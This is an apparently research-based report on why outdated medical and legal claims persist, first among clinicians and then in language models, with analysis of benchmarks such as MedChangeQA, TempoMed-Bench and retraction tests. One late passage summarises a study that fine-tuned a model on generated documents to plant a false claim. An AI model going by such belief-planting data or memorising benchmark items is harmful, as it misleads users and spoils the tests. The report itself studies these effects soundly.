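Veterans Affairs doctors receive salaries, so we can learn little from those interviews about how payment for each procedure affects doctors. The mastectomy case is more useful. Montini and Graham cite a 1986 comparison at a New York hospital in which both surgeons and the inpatient ward earned more from a mastectomy than from a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor and some tissue around it. But a lumpectomy also requires radiation, which brought in money for the hospital and for the specialists who gave it. The surgeons, who stood to lose income from a switch to lumpectomy, had the most influence over the patient's choice because they performed the biopsy and saw her first.

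Canadian surgeons receive the same fee for a mastectomy as for breast-conserving surgery, yet the mastectomy rate was above 50% among women who lived at least an hour and a half from a radiation center. The radiation that follows breast-conserving surgery usually takes about 25 daily visits, so many of these women may have chosen a mastectomy to avoid the travel.

Pressure from patients can also help end an old practice. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists in the women's health movement encouraged patients to consult other specialists and ask about smaller operations, and popular magazines covered the controversy. Montini and Graham argue that such forces shaped the outcome more than the trials did. They base this on one case and do not measure how much each force contributed.

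### The dispute over reviving a contradicted practice

Supporters of a practice often respond to an unfavorable trial by disputing it. Prasad and Ioannidis's main example is the use of stents, small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open, in patients with stable angina (predictable chest pain). In 2007, the COURAGE trial found that routinely opening the arteries was no better than starting with drugs alone. The number of these procedures in the United States fell by 13% in the month after publication but had returned to its old level by 2010.

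Defenders of stents argued that the trial had enrolled unrepresentative patients, and too few of them to detect a benefit. They also pointed out that some patients in the drug group later had the procedure, which would make the two groups' results look more alike. In 2012 the FAME 2 trial gave the defenders new support. Its doctors used pressure measurements inside the arteries to decide where to place stents, and their patients needed fewer later procedures than patients on drugs alone. But the trial found no difference in cardiac deaths, heart attacks or strokes.

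Prasad and Ioannidis reply that FAME 2 and COURAGE agree. Doctors had to place 10 stents to prevent one later procedure in FAME 2, and 12 in COURAGE. Prasad and Ioannidis propose that evidence for reviving a contradicted practice should use outcomes and comparison treatments at least as rigorous as those in the trial that contradicted it. Until such evidence exists, insurers could restrict payment and regulators could consider withdrawing approval.

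The defenders also have a reasonable case. A trial's average result can hide a group of patients who benefit, and a patient may want to avoid a second procedure even if doing so doesn't prolong life. Prasad and Ioannidis concede both points. Trials that contradict a practice are also sometimes wrong, as a few of Herrera-Perez and colleagues' candidates were. Even a sound trial, such as NICE-SUGAR, can leave open whether some patients benefit.

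But anyone who divides a trial's patients into enough groups will probably find one that by chance seems to benefit. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false finding is 64%. A promising subgroup is therefore a good reason to run a new trial in those patients, which the proposed standard allows, but a poor reason to keep treating everyone.

A harder disagreement is over what doctors should do in the meantime. Two randomized trials found no benefit from routinely wearing gowns and gloves around patients who carry drug-resistant bacteria. Some supporters answered that hospitals should stop only if the precautions prove harmful, but Prasad and Ioannidis think the lack of benefit is reason enough, given the cost. The supporters' argument is stronger for gowns than it would be for stents, because an unnecessary gown does much less harm than an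 unnecessary heart procedure.

### How much the remedies achieve

Most trials of ways to get clinicians to drop a practice have tried to persuade doctors. *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research* covers 227 trials, of which 85% targeted physicians and 51% tested educational sessions. Many also tested audit and feedback, in which doctors receive figures on their own practice, often compared with their colleagues'. The primary care results below come from *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a review of 140 randomized trials. The nursing result comes from *Effects of de-implementation strategies aimed at reducing low-value nursing procedures*.

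| Remedy | Evidence | Change in unwanted care |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | Six primary care trials | 4 percentage points lower |
| Education, feedback, decision support and combinations | Primary care trials | 10–35% lower in relative terms |
| Several strategies at once, including patient education | Primary care trials | 30–35% lower in relative terms |
| Various strategies | 12 controlled studies in nursing | 5% lower in relative terms (from 20% lower to 13% higher) |

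If 40 of every 100 patients received an unnecessary treatment, a relative reduction of 10% to 35% would leave 26 to 36 still receiving it. The evidence in primary care was of moderate certainty for education combined with audit and feedback, and of low or very low certainty for all other approaches. A broader overview, *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices*, covered 46 systematic reviews, but only 15 of them provided evidence that such efforts work.

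Announcing the evidence is less effective than active efforts to end a practice. Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues (2023) note in *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?* that publishing lists of practices to avoid is not enough, and Niven and colleagues found that active efforts had the best chance of success. Stent use fell after COURAGE and then recovered, which is consistent with this, although there was no comparison group.

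These trials also typically had only nine or ten months of follow-up, too short to detect a slow return to the old practice. Of the 227 trials, 85% measured the total volume of care, but only 28% measured low-value use. Total volume can fall for the wrong reason, for example if doctors begin withholding antibiotics from patients who need them.

Feedback can also backfire. Helfrich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance declined after more than a third of feedback interventions, especially when the feedback was about the person more than the task. They suggest that doctors who feel someone is restricting their freedom or questioning their judgment may become more attached to the practice, a response psychologists call reactance.

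A changed default avoids some of this because doctors don't have to admit a mistake. For instance, an electronic order form for colds can list over-the-counter remedies first and group all the prescription drugs after them. The study that Helfrich and colleagues cite for this idea used written cases, so it does not show how much prescribing would fall in a clinic. A hard stop is stricter because the software blocks the order.

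The best example of using payment to limit a practice is a restriction that Medicare imposed before the practice spread. In 2005 American regulators allowed doctors to use a stent called Wingspan in narrowed brain arteries, based on a single study without a comparison group. Medicare announced in 2006 that it would pay for the procedure only within a randomized trial. When that trial reported in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had suffered a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those given medical treatment alone. Prasad and Ioannidis estimate that only a few hundred Americans had received the device by then, and believe that Medicare's decision protected thousands of others.

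That case does not show what happens when an insurer stops paying for something doctors already do routinely. Insurers can also pay doctors for withholding an unnecessary treatment, or replace fees with fixed payments. Davidson and colleagues warn that fixed payments had unforeseen negative consequences in American managed care in the 1990s.

### Unlearning a practice and substituting for it

Helfrich and colleagues define unlearning as a deliberate change in a clinician's knowledge, beliefs and intentions about a practice, followed by a change in behavior. Substitution gives the clinician something else to do that prevents the old practice or makes it less likely. Either can happen without the other. A doctor may stop believing in a treatment when no alternative exists, or take up an alternative while still believing the old one works.

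They illustrate the difference with antipsychotic drugs, which doctors often give to agitated patients with dementia even though the drugs raise the risk of stroke and death. To promote unlearning, a nursing home could show its doctors the evidence of harm and how their prescribing compares with their colleagues'. To promote substitution, it could train nursing aides to look for causes of the agitation, such as untreated pain, and deal with them before anyone asks a doctor for a drug. The doctors might then prescribe less without having changed their minds.

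Some remedies combine substitution and unlearning. For the COPD patients on unnecessary steroids, a lung specialist could prepare an order that switches the patient to a better drug, attach an explanation, and leave the order for the family doctor to sign. Helfrich and colleagues propose testing how such an order works by withdrawing it after a while. If steroid prescriptions return to their old level, the order was a substitute and the doctors had not unlearned the practice. By the same test, a language model that gives the current answer only while someone supplies it with a current document has not unlearned the old answer.

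A substitute can also preserve part of the old practice. As American surgeons gave up radical mastectomy, they performed more modified radical mastectomies, which spare the chest muscles but still remove the whole breast. Montini and Graham believe that this alternative made the change easier. But pooled trials had shown that lumpectomy with radiation was as effective as mastectomy, and a study in 2000 found that surgeons were still using it in too few eligible women.

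## Finding out which overturned claims a model still holds

To find out which overturned claims a language model still holds, testers usually list claims that were corrected on a known date, write questions about them, and count answers that repeat the old claim separately from other errors. Several published tests don't separate these kinds of error, which makes their results hard to interpret.

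### Listing the claims

A claim belongs on the list only if the tester has dated sources for both the old and new versions. Successive editions of a guideline are an obvious place to look. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering it for advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its American approval for that use. A change like this is easy to miss because the new edition may contain nothing that contradicts the old advice.

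Comparing editions by hand is slow, so Guan, Jin and colleagues automated it in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026). They found 23,195 possible guidelines in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, and used a language model to link editions from the same organization on the same topic into 3,411 chains. A model then extracted the differences between old and new recommendations, and another checked that each pair concerned the same disease, patients and decision. It rejected a pair if, for example, the old edition covered "complicated diverticulitis" and the new one covered a single complication of it. Only 721 differences remained, partly because the archive lacked the full text of many older editions.

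Updated reviews are another source of overturned claims. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence and revises many of them as new trials appear. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 Cochrane review abstracts dating from 2000 to January 2024. They found 1,535 research questions with more than one version of the review, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them.

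Testers can also start from an existing catalog. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) turned 395 of the reversals listed by Herrera-Perez and colleagues into short claims labeled false. However, all of its well-supported false claims came from that list, while its equally well-supported true claims came from a source with a different style, so a program could tell them apart by wording alone. Practices that trials have reaffirmed, such as the 138 in *A decade of reversal*, would make better controls because they come from the same kind of article as the reversals.

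The answer key also needs dates. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) rechecked a Thai legal test they had built on the statutes of 2024 and found that, two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law. They also examined 53 legal benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded answers against a particular version of the law. Each question in a legal test also needs the date of the events. Courts generally apply the law in force at the time, so an answer based on today's statute can be wrong about a case from 2014.

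### Separating stale answers from other errors

Suppose the claim is the old glucose target for intensive care. A multiple-choice question could offer the current range of 140 to 180 mg/dL, the overturned range of 80 to 110, two ranges that no guideline has recommended for these patients, and "I don't know". The two never-recommended ranges are distractors, included to measure how often the model picks a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the old claim. They have to be believable. A target of 10 to 30 mg/dL would be useless because almost any model would rule out a range that would kill the patient.

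Let s be the share of answers that choose the overturned option, d the share that choose any distractor, and k the number of distractors. Then:

excess stale answers = s − d/k

A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer should choose the old option about as often as any single distractor, so the excess should be near zero. If the model chooses the old option 20% of the time and each of two distractors an average of 4% of the time, the excess is 16 percentage points.

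Models tend to pick options in certain positions, so Guan and colleagues asked each question three times with the options rearranged or relabeled. The question should also avoid hints such as "formerly" or "according to the latest evidence", unless the tester wants to measure how much they help.

Open questions are closer to real use, but someone has to classify the replies. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026), a language model sorted free-text answers into timely, superseded and unclear. Its labels matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers. Its main weakness was labelling as timely 8 of the 31 answers that people considered unclear, which would make the model being tested look slightly more up to date than it is. People also found the task hard. The two human annotators initially disagreed on 48 of the 200 answers, and a third person had to decide.

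### Changed verdicts in Cochrane reviews

Vladika and colleagues call their full set of questions MedRevQA and the 512 with changed verdicts MedChangeQA. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, drafted the questions and verdicts from the review abstracts, and two annotators checked all 512 changed verdicts by hand. Eight models answered without consulting outside sources, choosing "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The table shows how often each gave the old verdict.

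| Model | Released | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | January 2025 | 38.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | August 2023 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | February 2024 | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | November 2024 | 32.0% |

Five of these eight figures are consistent with random guessing. A model that chose among the three labels at random would match the old verdict a third of the time, and on 512 questions its rate would usually fall between 29.3% and 37.4%.

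The other three could owe their higher figures to a preference for one label. The old verdicts were "supported" for 152 questions, "refuted" for 123 and "not enough information" for 237. If a model's answers had no connection to the questions, the expected share of matches would be:

0.30 × S + 0.24 × R + 0.46 × N

where S, R and N are the shares of its answers that use each label. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the old verdicts without having learned any of them. DeepSeek-V3's 40.6% is what a model would get by giving that answer about two-thirds of the time and "supported" otherwise. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence that old verdicts persist.

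Vladika and colleagues also graded the models against both the old verdicts and the new ones. Six of the eight scored higher against the old verdicts, though Mistral's difference was only 0.2 points. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new ones. This comparison is more informative because it treats both sets of verdicts equally, but the mix of labels also differs between the two answer keys. The models' written explanations are more direct evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that the most common reason for a wrong verdict was reliance on outdated studies, sometimes including decade-old reviews.

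Most of the 512 changes are also milder than the reversal on tight glucose control. Every verdict changed, so the 237 questions that started at "not enough information" must have moved to "supported" or "refuted", and the 160 that now stand at "not enough information" must have started as one of those two. The verdict switched between "supported" and "refuted" on only the remaining 115 questions, or 22%. As an example of a milder change, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and a 2019 update concluded that they may help a little. A model that still answers "not enough information" is out of date and too cautious, but it isn't repeating a false claim.

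On the full set of 16,501 questions, the average score fell as the reviews became more recent, and it was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' training text ended in 2023, so the cutoff might explain the drop for 2023 and 2024 but not the earlier decline.

### Old and new editions of guidelines

Guan and colleagues turned their 721 differences into TempoMed-Bench. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two distractors and "I don't know", which makes it possible to distinguish retaining an old recommendation from guessing. The table shows results for six of the 14 models as percentages of all answers. The last column includes "I don't know" and replies in an invalid format.

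| Model | Released | Current option | Outdated option | Each distractor, on average | No usable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 45.0 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 45.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2025 | 53.7 | 15.6 | 3.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 54.9 | 25.3 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

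GPT-5 chose the two distractors a combined 2.9% of the time, or about 1.4% each, and chose the outdated option more than ten times as often as the average distractor. For Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was 3.6, but the gap between the outdated option and the average distractor was larger, at 18.3 percentage points compared with 13.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5 has the higher ratio because it rarely chose a distractor, even though it gave fewer outdated answers overall. The gap is more useful for choosing between models, since it is closer to the share of patients who would get old advice.

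Unlike the MedChangeQA percentages, this is good evidence that models favor outdated recommendations over other wrong answers. It probably overstates that preference, though, because some of the other wrong answers were easy to reject. The last option in a question about radiotherapy safety checklists was a fully automated system with no human verification or risk analysis. Someone who had read neither edition would still prefer the outdated option to that one.

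GPT-4o had the lowest stale rate in the table, 7.6%, but it gave no usable choice in 45.8% of cases and chose the current option less often than any other model. Reporting only the stale rate would make it look like the most up-to-date model.

Every question also named the guideline's organization and year, as in "according to the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity guideline issued in 2024". Doctors rarely ask that way. The year may help a model choose the newer recommendation, so the stale rate could be higher for questions that leave it out.

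Because the questions included the year, Guan and colleagues could also test historical knowledge. They changed the year to that of the older edition, which made the outdated option the correct one. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for current guidance. GPT-5 chose the right option 37.7% of the time for the older editions and 79.7% for the newer ones. (These figures seem to leave out unusable replies and "I don't know", which would explain why the second is higher than in the table.) This is a poor result if a model should still be able to report what people once recommended.

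It also shows that a low stale rate doesn't mean the old recommendation is gone from the weights. Counted the same way, GPT-5 chose the outdated option about 17% of the time when the question named the newer year and 38% when it named the older one. In many cases the model could produce the old recommendation but did so only when asked about the older year, which is what a user would want.

In a stricter test, models had to say whether a recommendation agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A perfect model would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the guidelines and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%. For 78% of the guidelines, GPT-5's answers followed no coherent pattern. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because each guideline required 54 answers. If one wrong answer broke the pattern, a model that was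 right 98% of the time would produce a perfect pattern for only about a third of the guidelines.

Search tools helped unevenly. With ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidance and from 37.7% to 51.9% on historical guidance. With Biomni, a biomedical research agent, its accuracy fell to 76.6% on current guidance but rose to 43.6% on historical guidance. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by less than four points with either tool on either type of guidance. In one failed case, the search returned the correct guideline along with other documents, and the model still chose the wrong option.

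### Agreement with advice that nobody gave

A tester can also show the model a recommendation and ask whether it is right, but the result depends heavily on how readily the model agrees with things. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a test, DriftMedQA (also known as ConflictMedQA), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025 and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. A language model then used both versions to write a total of 4,290 clinical scenarios, and seven models had to endorse or reject the advice.

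GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the "outdated" ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected the most, at 80%. A model that agreed with everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. GPT-4o had the best average of the seven models, 65%.

We can learn little about overturned knowledge from these rejection rates because Wu and colleagues invented the old advice. They might change an age limit from 60 to 70, for example, or replace one drug with another. Guidelines may never have recommended the altered version, so endorsing it shows only that a model accepted a plausible error in a long scenario, not that it had learned the advice as accepted practice.

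Invented advice could still serve as a control. If a model endorses 50% of genuinely overturned recommendations and 45% of invented ones, most of its endorsements of overturned advice come from a general tendency to agree. If it endorses 50% and 10%, that tendency explains only a small part of them. Running both sets through the same model would take little more work than running one.

### Retracted papers

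Retractions call for two tests, one of whether a model reports that a journal withdrew a paper and one of whether it repeats the paper's claim as established. Thelwall et al. (2025) ran both in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* For the first, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

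The prompt was about quality, so the model might have had the information about retractions without using it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly whether papers had been retracted. The test used 161 of the retracted papers, all withdrawn before October 2023. The models date from 2025, and their training text ran to at least mid-2024. Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B answered in 82% of cases that the paper had not been retracted. The figure was 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 70B.

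A model that labels a paper "not retracted" is not necessarily calling it sound. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published papers contained clear errors, they reported errors in most of them, and Gemma 3 did so in nearly all. Many of the wrong answers about retraction included the explanation that nothing in the supplied text indicated one. The models may have relied only on that text, in which case a prompt that asked them to answer from memory might have got better results.

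False alarms were rare. Among 34,070 valid papers, the models wrongly reported 28 retractions when given only the title and abstract, and 55 when given the full text. Nearly half of the full-text replies contained no usable answer, so the count of 55 covers only part of the set. Some false alarms included an entirely made-up retraction notice.

Other researchers got a very different result with a harder set of papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, 50 of his valid papers, and papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers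 and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes.

The difference in false alarms probably comes from the author's name, which reference lists include and Thelwall's prompts left out. Boldt's name often appears in writing about research misconduct, and the chatbots may have extended that association to all his work. A test with randomly chosen valid papers would miss this kind of error, so controls should include valid work by authors who have had other papers retracted. Journals and databases list retractions publicly, and looking a paper up is much more reliable than asking a model.

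A database can't show whether a model repeats the withdrawn claim, though. Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. It answered yes, or something close to it, two-thirds of the time. Some of those answers may be defensible, since a retracted claim can still be true. But at least one of the claims had been shown to be false more than ten years earlier. Adding claims from valid papers in the same fields would show whether the model was less likely to call retracted claims true.

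### Overruled precedents and amended laws

Overruled court decisions make good test material because the court itself declares that the old rule no longer holds. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases from an official list. They gave five models from 2025 the full text of each overruling decision and asked which earlier case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case correctly for 73.3% of the decisions and GPT-5 for 71.2%. The other three scored between 0.9% and 33.5%.

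When asked whether the later of two named cases had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 correctly answered "true" 75.4% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 42.4% of the time and mostly answered "unknown". When asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered "false" every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models did this just by comparing dates.

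GPT-5 did much worse on older decisions. It identified the overruled cases for 82.5% of decisions from 1954 onward but only 35.3% of those before 1882, though only 17 decisions were that old.

If the prompt includes the decision that overruled a precedent, the test measures reading. To find out whether a model still relies on the precedent, a tester would leave that decision out and pose a problem that the old and new rules resolve differently. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to this with 60 contract-law cases, ten of which turn on India's 2018 amendments to its law on contract remedies and related court decisions. GPT-5.2 got all 20 cases on basic contract formation and capacity right, but only seven of the ten on the amendments. Perplexity got six right and Meta AI five. Many of the errors reflected the pre-2018 law. Ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage,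 and they may also have been harder than the others.

### Settled and recent reversals

The tests so far mix corrections made years before a model's training ended with corrections made around its cutoff or later. Switching to a newer model may be enough to deal with the second kind. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* examined the effect of the cutoff with 363 questions on Covid-19 treatment, which covered differences between the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guidelines of August 2021 and June 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training text ended before June 2023, did significantly worse than newer models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored above 90%.

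The newer models are also better at most other tasks, so their later cutoffs may not explain the whole difference. Questions on advice that stayed the same between the two editions would have helped to separate the effect of the cutoff from that of general ability. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on their broader set of guidelines declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The decline included editions published well before the models' training ended. Covid-19 treatment attracted far more writing than most medical topics, which may be why newer models learned its changes so thoroughly.

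Ahmed and colleagues tested twelve models with questions they wrote about 33 medical reversals that were settled years before the models appeared and 87 that happened close to the end of training or later. The models answered without being given any documents. The table gives the share of correct answers for six of them.

| Model | Settled reversals | Recent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 89% |
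| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 61% |

Eight of the twelve models got all 33 settled reversals right, so even small models from 2024 can give the current answer to a direct question about a well-known reversal. A model with a perfect score on 33 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 9%. The recent questions may also have been harder for other reasons. Unclear replies counted as errors, so a wrong answer wasn't necessarily the old one.

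GPT-5's 15% rate of stale answers on TempoMed-Bench is compatible with the results on settled reversals because the two tests cover different material. A famous reversal prompts many articles about the mistake, but when a guideline committee changes a scan interval or a drug's place in the order of treatment, the only record may be the old and new editions of the guideline. A tester can therefore expect more stale answers on obscure changes than on the reversals that come to mind first.

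The newest model in these tests of unaided medical knowledge is an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. Ahmed and colleagues report that it answered 92% to 100% of their questions correctly without a document, depending on the field. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) includes the later GPT-5.6 models, but its results for them come from cases where the models were given the new guidance. Anyone using a model from late 2026 will need to run the questions again, because the older scores are at best a rough guide.

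A model could answer every direct question correctly and still not have fully dropped a claim. Almost all of these tests name the treatment or legal rule they ask about, which strongly cues the model to give the correction. A patient's chart with a glucose reading of 125 mg/dL gives no such cue, so a tester should also count how often the model proposes insulin for it. The control is the same chart with a reading of 200 mg/dL, where insulin is the right answer.

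## Why the old claim survives in a trained model

A model's training text often contains both an overturned claim and its correction. Training rewards the model for predicting that text, true or false, so the model's answer depends largely on how often each claim appears and on the text around it.

### A thousand documents about blood sugar

Suppose that 1,000 documents in the training text give a glucose target for adults in intensive care. In 900 of them the target is 80 to 110 mg/dL, and in the other 100 it is 140 to 180. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the old target after the words "the target is". Training minimizes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next. Averaged over the 1,000 documents, it is:

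loss = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 0.9, so a model that fits the text perfectly gives the old target a probability of 90%. If the software picks answers at random according to their probabilities, users will see the old target nine times out of ten. If it always picks the most probable answer, they will see the old target every time, despite the 100 corrections.

Now suppose that every document opens with its date, and that the documents divide as follows.

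| Date of document | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | 850 | 0 |
| 2009 or later | 50 | 100 |

Adding a date after 2009 to the question doesn't change the weights, but it makes the 150 documents in the bottom row the relevant ones. The new target then has a probability of 67%, so software that picks the most probable answer will always give it.

Real training is more complicated, because many documents show no date and the model also generalizes from related text. Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant, which can change the probabilities again.

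Even so, current models behave much like the example. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on a reform of July 1, 2025, when Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 models gave the correct new province for at least half of a set of old addresses, the study's threshold for knowing about the reform. Without that hint, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding only "as of" and a recent date to the question brought six of the 20 to 100%, though Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%. The date worked less well in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. With today's date there and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

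An old answer can be reasonable when the question names a district that no longer exists. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards, the smallest units, by their current names. When a ward's name had also existed before the reform, a DeepSeek model still gave only the old province 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in at least 85% of their answers, although they mostly gave the old one for old addresses. For those two models, using old or current names in the question had much the same effect as including a date.

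### Counting the old text

Phan and Nguyen didn't measure how much training text described each map. Vladika and colleagues did look for mentions of the Cochrane reviews in Dolma, the public text collection used to train OLMo 2, one of the eight models they tested. The Cochrane journal's name appears there 144,493 times. The mean and median number of times a review's title appears both fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. They attribute this to older findings having had longer to spread across the web.

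This shows that older reviews get more exposure, but not that the exposure causes stale answers. A writer can mention an old review to point out that a newer one contradicts it. Updated Cochrane reviews also often keep their titles, so counting titles can't separate the old verdict from the new. OLMo 2's results also fit the explanation poorly, since it scored higher against the new verdicts than against the old ones.

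Other evidence for the effect of frequency is stronger. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts more reliably than rare ones, a pattern that appears early in training and becomes clearer as training continues. This is still a correlation, since frequent facts may be easier for other reasons. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested the cause directly by training models further on sentences about 100 fictional people, arranged in pairs. Each run started from the same model and included 40 sentences about each person, and only how often each person appeared with a particular keyword changed. This shifted which person in a pair the model favored as the answer to a later question.

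### How models settle contradictions

True claims might have an advantage in training because they fit better with everything else. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) looked for this advantage by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model with no preference would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

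When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size in the main experiment. It fell below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. With a single false rule, the model's preference depended on how common that rule was in the examples. When 60% of the examples followed the false rule, the model found the false solution more probable in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, the figure was 90%.

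An overturned guideline resembles the single false rule more than the random errors, because the texts that repeat it give the same numbers and reasons, so there is little reason to expect training to filter it out. With one false rule of a different design, however, the models did shift somewhat toward the correct solutions. Krestnikov also makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger than those tested.

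The way a claim is written also affects how likely a model is to favor it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a model on two contradictory biographies of each of 1,000 fictional people, written in different styles. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's facts the higher probability 64% of the time. It also favored correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time.

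Li and colleagues then added text about other people that mostly agreed with the novels, and the preference for newspapers reversed. They attribute this to the model learning which features mark text that agrees with the majority. If they are right, the old glucose target had two advantages, because it appeared in journals and guidelines, and these agreed with each other for years.

However, citing a respected name may do little to make a model accept a claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on generated documents that all supported a false claim. The model accepted the claim about equally whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. It mattered much more whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly. This seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov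 and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. One possible reason is that the documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment included no conflicting sources.

The order of training can matter too. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, and repeated this for 24 starting facts. When each later fact was presented as a single repeated statement, the model afterwards answered only 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact correctly. When the later facts were presented through varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. Later training can therefore displace earlier facts even when it doesn't contradict them. But developers usually shuffle the text for a model's main training, so a guideline from 2012 may well come before a review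 from 2003, and the newer claim gains no advantage from being newer.

### Corrections that never reach the claim

A retraction notice is a separate document from the paper it withdraws and from the articles that cite that paper. Training on the notice makes its words more probable, but doesn't ensure that the model connects them to the paper or to the articles citing it. Often the training text doesn't include the notice. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, the collection of scientific papers within Dolma, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. Of 397 drawn at random, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction.

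Gracia found the same problem in a collection of European Union laws that developers use for training. The collection contained the laws as first published, including 1,989 of 2,082 errors that the EU had later corrected. Fewer than half of these errors were serious. When five models answered 59 questions about serious errors, 57% of their answers gave neither the uncorrected nor the corrected version. Of the remaining answers, 45% gave the uncorrected version.

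This doesn't show that the collection caused the errors. Gracia also compared a model trained on legal text with the general model it was built from, and the legal model did not favor the uncorrected wording any more than the general one did.

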